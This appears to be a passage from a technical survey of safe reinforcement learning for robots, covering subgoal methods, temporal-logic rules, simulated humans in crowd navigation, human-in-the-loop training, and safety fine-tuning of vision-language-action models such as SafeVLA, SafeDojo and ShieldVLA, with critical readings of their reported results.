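Probabilistic Option Shielding needs a ready-made list of skills. In other hierarchical methods, an upper policy sets intermediate targets, or *subgoals*, and a lower policy moves toward them. *Safe Policy Exploration Improvement via Subgoals* (Angulo, Gorbov and colleagues, 2024) used subgoals only in training, to help a policy with a Lagrange multiplier reach distant goals. On average across several simulated vehicles and robots, the policy collided in 3% of runs and succeeded in more than 80%.

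In *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov (2026) keep both policies after training and teach safety to each. For the upper policy, they train a classifier to estimate the probability that a subgoal is a safe place to be. The classifier isn't enough by itself, because the policy could choose a safe spot on the far side of an obstacle. So they also train a network to predict the total cost up to the end of the episode, and they limit that cost with a multiplier.

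The lower policy can break a limit on the way to a safe subgoal, for example by moving too fast. To discourage this during training, a world model simulates the policy's movements for a random number of steps, and the classifier rates the final state. The team keeps these simulations short because prediction errors build up. The check influences what the policy learns, but the trained robot runs without it, so it can't block unsafe movements after training.

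The researchers tested the method on two mazes for a four-legged robot, where each step too close to a wall costs 1, and on a seven-jointed arm that pushes an object past a hazardous area:

| Simulated task | Success | Mean cost (limit) | Best success without subgoals at run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-shaped maze | 88% | 15.2 (25) | 38% |
| W-shaped maze | 35% | 183 (200) | 5% |
| Pushing with an arm | 42% | 12.8 (25) | 5% |

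Choosing subgoals clearly helped with these long tasks. Some of the single-level methods had lower costs, but largely because their agents stayed where they were. In the C-shaped maze, a method called CUP had a cost of only 6.8 but never reached the goal.

The claim that the new method met its limit in every training run is less convincing. In the C-shaped maze, its mean cost was 15.2, with a spread of 17.3. If that spread is the standard deviation over the five training runs, at least one run must have exceeded the limit of 25, since costs can't be negative. The limits are also generous. The robot could spend 25 steps of a 500-step episode too close to a wall, and it would be hard to justify allowing the same for a person. All the hazards stood still, whereas a world model for a shared table would have to predict what a person does next.

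### Rules about what must come first

Some requirements are about the order of events. For example, a robot may carry a pan of hot oil across the kitchen only after the child has left. A cost function that depends only on current positions can't always express this, because whether a movement is acceptable may depend on what has already happened.

*Linear temporal logic* is a formal language for such rules. It starts from statements that are true or false at each moment and adds operators for time. "Always $a$" means $a$ is true at every moment, and "eventually $b$" means $b$ becomes true at some point. "$a$ until $b$" means $b$ becomes true at some point and $a$ is true at every moment before then.

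Zoellner, Manganaris and colleagues (2026), in *Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime*, gave this rule to a robot that pours crackers from a box into a bowl:

$$\text{upright} \;\;\mathbf{U}\;\; \text{near bowl}$$

The letter $\mathbf{U}$ stands for "until", so the robot must keep the box upright until it is near the bowl. A program can translate the rule into an *automaton*, a small diagram of stages that records how far the robot has got. Here the robot starts in a carrying stage, and at each moment one of three things happens:

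- If the box is near the bowl, the automaton moves to "satisfied" and stays there.
- If the box is upright but not yet near the bowl, the automaton stays in the carrying stage.
- If the box is neither upright nor near the bowl, the automaton moves to "violated" and stays there.

If the box tips halfway, straightening it doesn't help. The automaton could also check the choices of a language-model planner, which may overlook a hazard. But a rule can easily leave something out. In this example, the rule no longer applies once the box has been near the bowl, so the robot could spill the remaining crackers while putting the box back. Someone has to think of that case and write another rule.

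The rule combines a *safety* requirement, that the box never tips too early, with a *liveness* requirement, that it eventually reaches the bowl. A robot that never picks up the box meets the first but not the second. In *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning*, Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi (2025) use this split to train a policy. They add the automaton's stage to the state, so the policy's actions can depend on what has already happened. At each stage, the policy has to avoid any transition from which the task can no longer succeed, and the remaining transitions supply the next subgoal. The policy considers only actions whose lowest future safety margin is predicted to be positive, much as in Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, and picks the one with the highest expected return.

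One test rule required a robot to stay out of a region until it had reached a first goal, then go on to a second. The trained policies succeeded in 60% of runs with a simple point robot, 97.5% with a quadcopter and 87.5% with a four-legged robot. Neither of two earlier methods exceeded 2.5% with any of these robots. When the researchers replaced the safety margin with an ordinary sum of costs, the average success rate on tasks with safety rules fell from 75% to 5%. They also ran a policy on a real UR5e, a six-jointed arm, which moved between three points in a storage cabinet. The simulated cabinet matched the real one exactly, and no one reached into the cabinet during the test.

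Learning a rule this way doesn't prevent violations during training. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints* (2026) makes the same objection to methods that only reward a policy for satisfying a rule. On a real robot, each violation may interrupt training and require someone to step in.

Zoellner and colleagues gave their robot its rules only after training, when it was about to start the task. The robot, also a UR5e, had learned to pour by imitating 130 demonstrations, without reinforcement learning. At each decision, the policy proposes several short movements. A second network predicts which event each movement will lead to, such as pouring into the left bowl, and the robot makes the movement whose predicted event brings the automaton closest to completion. If a rule limits something the robot can measure continuously, such as an angle, the system can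 also adjust the chosen movement before the robot makes it.

The team ran 20 trials on the real arm for each of four instructions, including one with the upright rule. In five more trials, the robot had to alternate between the two bowls and completed three full cycles every time. The clearest evidence on safety comes from a simulation with a drawer, a switch and a sliding door, where the robot had to finish a task while avoiding a region, holding its gripper at a set angle, or keeping the gripper open. Without the adjustment, it did both in 14% of runs on average. With the adjustment, it did both in 92.7%, though in only 82% when it had to hold the angle. The team doesn't guarantee that the robot will satisfy its rules, because the controller looks only one event ahead.

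Methods that do offer a guarantee depend on rules written by an engineer. According to *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey of robot manipulation, a shield built from such rules can block unsafe actions when the rules and the model of the system are explicit, but the guarantee covers only those rules. It also relies on the sensors used to check whether each statement in a rule is true, so a rule about the child in the kitchen doesn't help if the child is behind the table, where the camera can't see.

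A person can also stop the robot from satisfying a rule. In *Maximal Adaptation, Minimal Guidance*, Gitelson, Nayak and colleagues (2025) had a Panda arm and a person take turns placing blocks on a three-by-three grid. The robot's rule was to keep returning to layouts with at least four filled cells and no two filled cells side by side. If the person was trying to fill a diagonal and the robot kept building a different layout, the two could block each other forever. The robot therefore chose at random among all the moves its rule allowed, which let it adapt to the person's pattern. If the person still obstructed it too often, a display showed a request for a particular move, such as removing a block.

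The robot is certain to complete its task only if the person eventually follows the request on the display. In a second test, a simulated cooking game, the robot and a simulated person aimed for soups with different numbers of onions. When the robot tolerated obstruction up to 7% of the time, each got the right soup about half the time. In both tests the robot and the person took turns, so the robot never had to choose a task while the person was already reaching toward the same place.

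## People who react to the robot and correct it

When a robot and a person move at the same time at a shared table or in a corridor, each changes course in response to the other. A robot trained in simulation can learn to do this only if the simulated person also reacts to the robot.

### Four stand-ins for a person

The simplest stand-in for a person moves at random, like the arms in Liu and colleagues' table task. Its movements follow no pattern, so the robot can't learn from it that someone who has just placed a screw will probably reach for the screwdriver.

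A replayed recording of a real person captures that person's habits, but it doesn't react to the robot. If the robot gets in the way, the recorded arm runs into it where a real person would have stopped. The robot may therefore become too cautious, or learn to time its movements to a handful of recordings.

A learned predictor uses a person's recent movements to estimate where they will be next. The robot usually receives this estimate as an input, while the simulated people's movements come from a separate source. The predictor is less accurate when people behave unlike those in its training data, and a robot that relies on it may then steer into someone's path.

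Simulated people can be programmed to react to the robot. A common rule for this is ORCA (optimal reciprocal collision avoidance), in which everyone picks a velocity that avoids a collision, provided the others do their share of the avoiding. Among simulated people, only those who react can teach a robot how its movement affects people. But the robot may also learn to push ahead, because these simulated people always give way.

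### Replayed people in Human-Robot Gym

*Human-Robot Gym* (Thumm, Trost and Althoff, 2024) has eight simulated tasks built around replayed motion capture. In some, the robot only shares a space with the person, while in others they hand over an object, lift something together or build a stack. Each task has 8 to 15 recordings, made with the task's objects in place. The simulator picks one at random for each episode and slightly changes the person's starting position and direction.

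Recordings cause trouble when the person has to wait for the robot. In an earlier handover simulator, the hand went completely still once it had presented the object. Human-Robot Gym instead marks a waiting phase in each recording and plays it back and forth:

$$t_A = t_I + \sum_i v_i \sin\bigl(\omega_i\,(t - t_I)\bigr)$$

Here $t$ is the current time, $t_I$ is when the wait begins, and $t_A$ is the point in the recording that the simulator shows. The sizes $v_i$ and speeds $\omega_i$ of the waves change at random between episodes. With a single wave of size 0.5 seconds, playback moves back and forth between half a second before and half a second after $t_I$, so the waiting hand sways a little. When the robot delivers the object, playback continues past the wait. The simulated person therefore responds to the robot finishing a step but not to how the robot moves.

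The built-in SARA shield checks the robot's movement 25 times per action. In most tasks it stops the robot before contact. In the two handover tasks, where contact is unavoidable, it slows the robot to 5 mm/s before any possible touch.

The team trained policies for six of the tasks with SAC. The policies did well at reaching a target and moving an object, the two tasks in which the robot only works near the person. With an extra reward for imitating a hand-written controller, the robot moved the object successfully in nearly 100% of attempts, more often than the controller itself. The policies could still improve at lifting together with the person and giving the person an object, and no version learned to take an object from the person or to stack with them. These last two tasks also involve the hardest grasping, so the person's movement may not be the main reason for the failures.

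With so few recordings, a policy might memorise them. To check for this, the team trained the lifting policy on seven of the nine recordings and tested it on the other two, repeating this for five different splits. Its reward and success rate were only slightly lower on the unseen recordings. This is good evidence against memorisation, but the human motion in the unseen recordings didn't respond to the robot either, so the test can't show what would happen if someone let go because the robot lifted too fast.

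### The freezing-robot problem

A robot that assumes the worst about people may have no move it can classify as safe. Suppose it meets someone in the middle of a corridor 2 m wide. At 1.6 m/s, the person could reach either wall in under a second, so the robot has to wait. *L2B* (2020) describes this *freezing robot problem* in crowds. Above a certain level of congestion, the planner classifies every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stands still or takes unnecessary detours.

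*Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) repeats an argument that even perfect prediction of each person would not be enough to keep a robot moving. Suppose the robot knows that a person 0.5 m wide will walk exactly down the middle of a 2 m corridor, leaving 0.75 m on each side. A robot 0.6 m wide that must keep 0.2 m away needs 0.8 m, so it still waits. A real person would probably see the robot and step 10 cm aside, which would make enough room, but the prediction misses this because it assumes the robot isn't there.

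Interaction-aware planning therefore treats the person's path as dependent on the robot's. The planner in *Viewing Robot Navigation in Human Environment as a Cooperative Activity* (2017) plans both paths together, so that the robot and the person each give up some room. The robot then starts along its path, which also shows the person a way past. A robot can also ask for room. *Target Reaching Behaviour for Unfreezing the Robot* (2020) describes earlier systems that cleared a path with speech or a light touch.

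This works only if the person cooperates, and someone looking at a phone may not. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SoNIC*, measured how much this matters for a wheeled robot in a simulated crowd. They trained some policies among people who avoided the robot and others among people who ignored it, then tested both kinds in both crowds:

| Training crowd | Collisions when people avoid the robot | Collisions when people ignore it |
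|---|---|---|
| Avoids the robot | 0.93% of runs | 49.52% |
| Ignores the robot | 0.08% | 2.93% |

Training among people who ignored the robot led to fewer collisions in both crowds. This is a strong argument for training with simulated people who don't react, at least where the robot has room to go around them. The simulated area had 20 people in 144 square metres, and the robot almost never ran out of time. In a narrow corridor, a robot trained without people's cooperation might wait much longer.

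*Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal, 2026) tested much denser crowds, with up to 21 people in a 3 by 3 m area. A robot that followed ORCA and knew everyone's exact position and velocity reached its goal without a collision in 95.2% of runs with 11 people, but in only 74.8% with 21. It also froze more often as the crowd grew. A policy trained with PPO and a penalty for coming close to people reached its goal without a collision in 96.2% of runs with 11 people and 86.4% with 21, and stood still less than 1% of the time. Counting runs with collisions, it reached its goal in over 98% of runs at every density, so with 21 people it hit someone in at least one run in nine.

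A sensible compromise is probably to model people as cooperative in the planner but not rely on their cooperation in the shield. The robot can then move forward slowly to encourage the person to make room, and stop if they don't.

### Limiting intrusions in a crowd

SoNIC combines a learned predictor with a limit on expected cost. At each step, the policy receives five predicted positions for every person and an error margin for each prediction. The margins come from *adaptive conformal inference*, which adjusts them while the robot moves. The camera-based shield of Thumm, Frei and colleagues instead used factors fixed in advance. With one of the settings used for SoNIC, a margin grows by 9 cm after a step if the latest prediction error exceeded it and shrinks by 1 cm otherwise. These changes balance when one error in ten exceeds the margin, so the margin should cover about 90% of errors.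 If someone suddenly changes direction, the margin widens within a few steps.

PPO with a Lagrange multiplier limits how far the robot intrudes into a 25 cm buffer around each person or into the margins around their next two predicted positions. The limit is a total of about 0.16 m per run. In the results below, people ignore the robot, and intrusion time is the share of time the robot spends where someone is about to walk.

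| Method | Success | Collisions | Intrusion time | Mean time to goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORCA | 67.84% | 27.52% | 1.10% | 22.8 s |
| CrowdNav++, an earlier learned policy | 86.80% | 13.20% | 7.71% | 14.1 s |
| Retuned policy without margins | 92.67% | 7.33% | 10.62% | 12.9 s |
| Margins and a fixed penalty for intrusions | 94.91% | 5.09% | 6.68% | 13.5 s |
| Margins and a limit on collisions | 93.79% | 5.71% | 4.74% | 19.9 s |
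| SoNIC | 96.93% | 2.93% | 2.72% | 17.5 s |

SoNIC collided less than a quarter as often as CrowdNav++. However, more than half of that improvement came from retuning the ordinary policy, before the team added margins or a limit. The fixed penalty is a closer comparison, since it applies to the same intrusions. Replacing it with a limit reduced collisions from 5.09% to 2.93%, but trips took 30% longer. The team seems to have tried only one penalty weight, so a heavier penalty might have narrowed the gap.

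Limiting collisions directly worked less well. The policy collided in 5.71% of runs, above the 3% target. Yao and colleagues say this is because a collision gives the robot only one signal, at the very end of a run, while intrusions signal much earlier that it is getting too close.

When a fifth of the people moved at up to 2 m/s, faster than anyone in training, SoNIC's collision rate rose to 12.75% and CrowdNav++'s to 28.08%. The margins help with unfamiliar behaviour, but they don't make the robot safe around people moving fast. A later version of the study, *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), added a stronger baseline, which collided in 10.91% of ordinary runs. The team also ran SoNIC on a real robot among people on a terrace. They report no collision rate for these trials but mention failures when the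 laser scanner missed someone.

### Turning a spoken preference into a constraint

In SoNIC, an engineer decided what counts as an intrusion. The people around a robot can also supply such requirements by showing the robot what to do, taking over when it goes wrong, or telling it what they want.

A demonstration shows what someone did, but not which alternatives they rejected or why. If a carer always carries a knife low, the robot can't tell whether carrying it high is dangerous or just tiring. A person can name the problem directly in a spoken request, but the robot has to turn the request into something it can measure.

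Wu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Embodiment Meets Environment*, do this for robots that help with feeding, washing, grooming and cooking. Their system, E²-CARE, doesn't learn the constraint by trial and error. It uses a large language model to write one, in four steps:

1. Cameras and recognition software build a map of the objects, the people, and the parts of the robot, including any tool it holds.
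2. The language model receives the task, the user's stated preference and the relevant part of the map. It writes each constraint as a robot part, an object or person, a quantity to measure, a rule and a threshold. For someone who is eating in front of the television, it can tell the robot to stay out of the region between the person and the screen.
3. A program turns each constraint into a control barrier function $h$.
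4. While the robot moves, a filter looks for the command $u$ closest to the one its skill proposed, $u_{\text{cmd}}$:

$$\min_{u,\,s}\; \lVert u - u_{\text{cmd}} \rVert^2 + \sum_i s_i^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h_i^{\text{soft}} \ge -\alpha(h_i^{\text{soft}}) - s_i, \quad \dot h_j^{\text{hard}} \ge -\alpha(h_j^{\text{hard}})$$

The slack $s_i \ge 0$ lets the robot relax a *soft* constraint for a penalty, but not a *hard* one, such as a minimum distance of 10 cm from people. Engineers set the hard constraints in advance, and the language model generates only soft ones. This limits the damage if the model translates a request incorrectly, but it also lets the robot override a request that really is about safety. Even the rule against pointing a knife at someone appears to be soft, since it isn't among the hard constraints the team lists for cutting.

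Given a perfect map, the model found 89% to 95% of the constraints that three people had written for the same scenes, depending on the task. In simulation with ordinary perception, the robot satisfied all its constraints 96.1% of the time when feeding someone in front of the television, but only 65.9% when washing someone in bed. Without the constraints, the figures were 34.8% and 41.6%.

### Training with a person ready to take over

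A person can also watch the robot while it trains and take control when something goes wrong. This makes training on real hardware practical for some tasks. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduced a method called HIL-SERL, with which robots reached a 100% success rate on nearly all tasks after 1 to 2.5 hours of training. The tasks included fitting a timing belt and inserting a memory module. The operator took over for long stretches at first and only briefly later.

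HIL-SERL learns from what the operator does after taking over. *GAINS* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also learns from the takeover itself. On a real robot, the policy receives 10 points for completing the task, loses 1 for the step just before an intervention, and loses 0.05 for every other step. A network estimates the range of returns that might follow an action, because an operator may not intervene every time the same situation arises. Before each step, the policy proposes several actions, and the robot takes the one with the best average over the lower part of that range. In the team's example, this is the lower 70% of outcomes, which makes the method only mildly pessimistic.

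The team tested GAINS on two real arms, one picking up a spoon and the other inserting a USB plug. Both reached a success rate of over 90% within 35 to 60 minutes. They also finished faster than the human demonstrators. The success rate counts any attempt with an intervention as a failure and covers only the last ten attempts of each training run, averaged over three runs.

In a simulated task with boxes, the trained policy had no safety violations. Removing the pessimistic choice of actions led to 28 more violations during training. But a violation meant only that the arm left its workspace, moved too fast or hit itself, and none of the tasks involved working beside a person. The results show that interventions can train a capable robot quickly, but they provide little evidence about whether it would be safe near people.

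### What an intervention reveals about danger

An intervention shows that the operator preferred to take over, but not why. According to *Res-HIL* (2026), operators replace actions that are "unsafe or unproductive". *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) categorizes the situations in which HIL-SERL needs help, and one category covers obstacles that the robot might hit or get stuck on. A policy that learns to avoid interventions therefore learns to avoid a mix of danger and wasted time.

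The timing of interventions is also unreliable. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues showed two operators 100 videos of robot failures, five times each, and asked when they would step in. More than half of the interventions differed by over a third of a second between viewings. For one operator, 13% differed by more than 3.3 seconds. An arm moving at 1 m/s travels 33 cm in a third of a second, so a penalty on the last step before an intervention can easily fall on a harmless movement. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) points out that existing methods treat every step of a successful attempt alike, even if the operator had to rescue it halfway, so the robot may get credit for the mistake that made the rescue necessary.

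Because an intervention prevents the outcome, it also leaves no record of how bad that outcome would have been. In GAINS the robot loses 1 point whether the operator prevented damage to a cable or an injury to a finger. An attempt that succeeds after one intervention still earns about 9 points, so the robot can accept interventions in order to succeed, as with any fixed penalty. If the operator does nothing, the movement may have been safe, or the operator may have missed the danger. Operators could give clearer information by pressing a separate button when they intervene for safety reasons. An engineer could then count those interventions separately from the reward and set a limit on them.

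### The human-centred framework

Gu, Kshirsagar and colleagues (2023) propose a broader role for people in *A Human-Centered Safe Robot Reinforcement Learning Framework with Interactive Behaviors*. They divide safe robot learning into three stages. The robot first explores without causing harm, then learns what people want and consider acceptable, and finally works with them toward shared goals. Throughout, people should correct the robot, and the robot should ask questions, explain its decisions and show when it is unsure, for example with a hesitant gesture.

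The paper is a research agenda, with no algorithm or experiment. Its main criticism, that most safe reinforcement learning ignores how people and robots influence each other, still applies to much of the work since. The order of its stages is less convincing. A robot can't explore safely until someone has told it what to avoid, so in practice the first two stages have to overlap.

Researchers have since built parts of what the paper describes, but apparently not in a single system. Gu and colleagues thought that supervising a robot's exploration would take a prohibitive amount of human labour in complex applications. HIL-SERL and GAINS reduced this labour to an hour or two per task, but someone has to repeat it for each new task. GAINS also handles operators whose timing is inconsistent, but not those who misjudge a danger or deliberately mislead the robot. E²-CARE lets users state their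 preferences. For the third stage, Human-Robot Gym provides a way to test collaboration, but the team did not solve its hardest tasks in their experiments.

Researchers have paid the least attention to communication from the robot to the person. One of the few examples is Gitelson and colleagues' block game, in which a display showed the person a request for a particular move.

### Feeling safe and being safe

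How safe people feel beside a robot may not match how safe it is. For example, a shielded arm that always stops 10 cm from someone's face would never touch them, but few people would feel at ease working next to it.

Wu, Tong and colleagues ran E²-CARE on two real robot arms and asked five participants in each scenario how safe they felt. When the robot fed someone at a table with other people, participants rated it significantly higher for perceived safety, appropriate behaviour and satisfaction with the constraints than without them. The largest gain was in appropriate behaviour. In the cooking scenario, participants consistently felt safe even though the robot held a sharp knife. One said the robot "seemed aware of my movement" because it turned the blade away. The team did not test cooking without the constraints because they considered it too dangerous.

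In simulation, the same system broke at least one constraint 8% of the time when cooking near the person it was helping, and 17% of the time with a caregiver present. Many of these constraints concern preferences rather than injury, and the simulated and real trials differed, so the figures don't prove that the participants were wrong to feel safe. But people who see the robot react to one movement can feel reassured without knowing how often it will fail to react.

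The crowd results also show that polite behaviour isn't necessarily safe. ORCA spent the least time in people's way, 1.10%, yet it collided in more than a quarter of runs. A robot that usually keeps a respectful distance could therefore seem safer than it is. In Sun and colleagues' dressing trials, by contrast, participants' preferences matched the measurements, as they preferred the method that pulled least on their arm. They could feel that force directly, which isn't possible with a small chance of a serious accident.

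The participants in the E²-CARE study were also aged 20 to 26, but the robot is meant for people with limited mobility. Someone who can't move out of a knife's reach may need the robot to do more than turn the blade away before they feel safe.

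## Safety training for vision-language-action models

Most of the robots described so far learned their task from a reward. A vision-language-action model (VLA) usually first learns from recordings of the task done well, so it can be fairly capable before it has had any training on what counts as harm.

### What imitation leaves out

Each recorded step contains an observation $o_t$, an instruction $l$ and the action $a_t$ that the demonstrator took. Training makes those actions as probable as possible:

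$$\max_{\pi}\; \sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid o_t, l)$$

This formula has no cost term. If the demonstrators always carried a cup past a vase at a distance of 10 cm, training typically penalizes a 3 cm drift toward the vase the same as a 3 cm drift away from it. The recordings also don't show whether people avoided a movement because it was dangerous or because they didn't need it.

A VLA trained only on safe demonstrations can still cause collisions. In a test reported in *SafeDojo* (2026), OpenVLA-OFT, an existing VLA, learned simulated tabletop tasks only from collision-free demonstrations, but the arm still hit an obstacle in 36% of its test runs. One likely reason is that small errors took the arm off the demonstrated path, and no demonstration showed how to get back safely.

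Unlike imitation learning, constrained fine-tuning has the VLA attempt the task itself, so its training includes the results of its own mistakes. It also measures harm separately from task reward and sets a limit on the expected amount.

### SafeVLA and its five hazards

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, applied this to SPOC, a VLA that had learned by imitation in simulated homes. SPOC controls a wheeled robot with one arm. The robot's three tasks were to find an object somewhere in a home, to pick up an object in front of it, and to fetch an object, which combines the first two.

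A cost can only teach the robot something if unsafe events happen during training. The team therefore drew on 150,000 computer-generated indoor scenes and a library of 800,000 objects, and looked for five kinds of hazard:

- The robot drives into a narrow corner and gets stuck or keeps bumping into things.
- It hits something that it saw earlier but that is no longer in view.
- It damages fragile items close to the one it is handling.
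- It disturbs a badly placed object, such as a knife on the edge of a table, and the object falls.
- It touches dangerous equipment, such as a stove that is switched on.

The simulator can detect the first and last of these from a single step, and it adds a cost of 1 at each step where they occur. The other three depend on a sequence of steps, so the simulator adds the cost of 1 at the last step of the sequence. The robot may have made its mistake much earlier, as with the toppling red blocks.

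The team trained the policy with PPO and applied a single Lagrange multiplier to the sum of the five costs. A knife knocked off a table therefore counts the same as one bump against a wall.

The table gives the success rate and the average cost per run:

| Training after imitation | Find | Pick up | Fetch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0%, cost 13.5 | 86.0%, cost 10.3 | 14.0%, cost 14.0 |
| Task reward only | 82.2%, cost 12.4 | 91.2%, cost 7.1 | 60.5%, cost 43.4 |
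| Fixed penalty for unsafe events | 75.0%, cost 4.8 | 91.8%, cost 7.5 | 45.0%, cost 18.2 |
| SafeVLA | 86.5%, cost 1.9 | 92.8%, cost 0.4 | 63.7%, cost 8.1 |

Training on the task reward alone made the robot much better at fetching but tripled its safety cost, probably because a robot that gets further has more chances to collide with things. Zhang and colleagues report that SafeVLA's safety cost, summed over the three tasks, was 83.58% lower than with the task reward alone. Its success rate was 3.85% higher in relative terms, or about three percentage points.

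The size of the cost reduction depends largely on the chosen limit. For the finding task, the team set the limit at about 2.3 per run, which was 20% of the task-only version's cost, so meeting it required an 80% cut. The result is good evidence that the constraint works. But the team did not base the limit on how many accidents a household would accept, and the robot still averaged about eight violations per fetching run.

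The multiplier outperformed a fixed penalty more clearly here than in most of the earlier experiments. The penalty reduced the cost of finding and fetching, but it also reduced success and did not help with picking up. The team also tried other fixed weights, but none that met the cost limit matched the multiplier's success rate.

The hazards in the training scenes also seem to matter. A model trained in simple one-room scenes without hazards had a cost of 5.0 and a success rate of 64.5% when finding an object, and was no safer than the version with a fixed penalty. But the test changed both the rooms and the hazards, so it can't separate their effects.

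SafeVLA's most useful property may be how it behaves when it can't complete a task. The robots were tested with unfamiliar goals and instructions that made success almost impossible. The version trained only to complete tasks kept moving and colliding, with an average safety cost of 71.7. SafeVLA's average was 2.2 because it explored cautiously for a while and then mostly stopped. Stopping is the right response for a household robot that has misunderstood a request.

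When the team changed the colours, lighting or materials in the finding task, the robot's average cost rose from 1.9 to between 2.5 and 3.2, above the limit of 2.3. This matters in homes, where the lighting changes every evening, although the robot was still far safer than the versions without a constraint.

### SafeDojo and GRPO

SafeVLA learned from collisions in a simulator that could detect every hazard. *SafeDojo* runs the trial and error in a video world model instead. This model takes the current image, the instruction and the next eight small movements, and generates eight future frames. The policy then chooses its next eight movements based on the predicted scene.

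Two further networks score these imagined runs. One estimates from each predicted frame whether the task is succeeding. The other, the contact predictor, uses the world model's current latent state and the eight proposed movements to estimate the probability of hitting an obstacle at each step. The reward of a run is its average success score, and its cost is the average contact probability over its 16 riskiest steps. If the cost were averaged over the whole run, a short collision in a long, otherwise safe run would barely raise it.

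The policy learns by *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO). PPO needs an additional network to estimate how well a run should go on average, so that it can tell which actions did better. GRPO instead makes a group of attempts from the same starting point, 16 in SafeDojo, and compares them with each other:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}$$

Here $R_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards. If two of four attempts earn 1 and the other two earn 0, the advantages are 1, 1, −1 and −1. The update makes the actions of the better attempts more probable, with the same clipping as PPO.

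To include safety, SafeDojo computes one advantage from the rewards and another from the costs, and combines them with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$:

$$\hat{A}_i = \hat{A}_i^{R} - \lambda\, \hat{A}_i^{C}$$

Suppose four attempts cover every combination of success or failure, with or without a collision. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the safe success gets an advantage of 1.2, the success with a collision 0.8, the safe failure −0.8 and the failure with a collision −1.2. Training still reinforces the success with a collision, though less strongly than the safe one. It would discourage that attempt only if $\lambda$ were above 1. If all 16 attempts in a group have the same predicted cost, their cost advantages are zero, so the policy gets no safety signal from that group even if every attempt caused a collision.

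In SafeDojo, the multiplier $\lambda$ starts at 0.2 and has little time to adjust, because training lasts only 20 to 100 updates. On one task, starting it at 0.6 reduced the share of runs that succeeded without a collision from 58% to 26%. The starting value therefore needs tuning much like a penalty weight does, even though a multiplier is supposed to make such tuning unnecessary.

The tests used SafeLIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks with obstacles that Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *VLSA*. All the methods below started from the same VLA, the one trained on collision-free demonstrations, and each row covers 16 tasks with an obstacle near the target:

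| Further training | Success | Success without a collision | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.1% | 39.0% | 36.1% |
| World model, task reward only (WMPO) | 60.6% | 44.9% | 35.6% |
| SafeVLA's method | 54.3% | 45.0% | 28.8% |
| SafeDojo | 64.5% | 53.3% | 27.3% |

SafeDojo led SafeVLA's method by 8.25 percentage points in collision-free success, mostly because it completed more tasks. It collided almost as often, and about 83% of successes were collision-free under both methods. When the obstacles were further away, in the arm's path, both methods had about 50% collision-free success.

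SafeDojo's advantage was larger on real Franka arms, where each method had 50 trials over five tasks with a box in the way. SafeDojo completed 76% of the trials, and 70% without touching the box. SafeVLA's method completed 40%, and 36% without contact. WoVR, a world-model method without a safety cost, completed 66% but only 22% without contact, so the safety cost changed how the arm moved. Ten trials per task is a small sample, but the difference between 70% and 22% is too large to be chance.

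Training required recorded collisions, but none involved a real robot, which is an advantage over learning by trial and error on hardware. The world model and the two judging networks trained on 1,500 simulated runs for each group of four tasks, and half of those runs contained a collision. The labels record only whether contact happened, so the contact predictor can't distinguish a light touch from a hard blow.

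### ShieldVLA: pursuing reward only where safety can be kept

SafeVLA and SafeDojo both weigh a penalty for harm against the reward, so a large enough reward can still outweigh the penalty. *ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) instead optimizes only for reward when the robot can still avoid harm, and only for safety when the robot is close to losing that ability.

To tell the two apart, they train a network to estimate the Hamilton-Jacobi value, the lowest safety margin the robot will meet from now on if it acts as safely as possible. The network takes an image $o$ and an action $a$ and outputs the value $Q_s(o,a)$. Training then depends on a threshold $\delta$:

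$$\text{if } Q_s(o,a) > \delta:\ \text{ordinary PPO update for reward}, \qquad \text{otherwise: change } a \text{ to raise } Q_s$$

In the second case, training ignores reward, however large. The weight on these safety updates rises when the average cost is over budget, as a multiplier would, but it does not affect the reward updates. The trained VLA runs without a check on its actions, so ShieldVLA, despite its name, is not a shield in the same sense as the SARA shield.

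The value network needs a safety margin for every image. A simulator can compute distances, but a camera image doesn't come with a label. Tayal and Nambi obtain the margin from a vision-language model (VLM) in three steps:

1. The VLM rates each image on several specific questions, each on a scale from 0 to 1. For navigation there are five, about the distance to the nearest obstacle, whether the robot is heading toward it, whether they are touching, how much of it is hidden and how much room there is to manoeuvre.
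2. A program adds up the ratings with fixed weights. Distance and contact count most.
3. A simple statistical model converts the sum into a margin. It learns from one label per run, which records whether anything unsafe happened. The margin is zero where an image is equally likely to come from a safe or an unsafe run.

The label in step 3 is crude because it marks every image from an unsafe run as unsafe, including images from long before the collision.

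Tayal and Nambi compared ShieldVLA with SafeVLA's method in five simulated environments, with 200 test runs in each. Success here means reaching the goal without any violation.

| Environment | SafeVLA: success, cost | ShieldVLA: success, cost |
|---|---|---|
| Car seen from above | 0.22, 2.66 | 0.32, 1.30 |
| Wheeled robot, one obstacle | 0.34, 14.6 | 0.54, 6.90 |
| SafeVLA's navigation task | 0.59, 1.82 | 0.68, 1.44 |
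| SafeVLA's fetching task | 0.34, 8.98 | 0.49, 5.50 |
| Arm reaching past a cylinder | 0.34, 13.4 | 0.45, 3.50 |

The reported averages for ShieldVLA are a 57% reduction in cost and a 13-percentage-point gain in success. The gain in success matches the table, but the cost reduction comes to 55% if the costs are added up first, or 47% if each environment counts equally. ShieldVLA did better in all five environments, although even in its best result about a third of runs failed or broke a safety rule.

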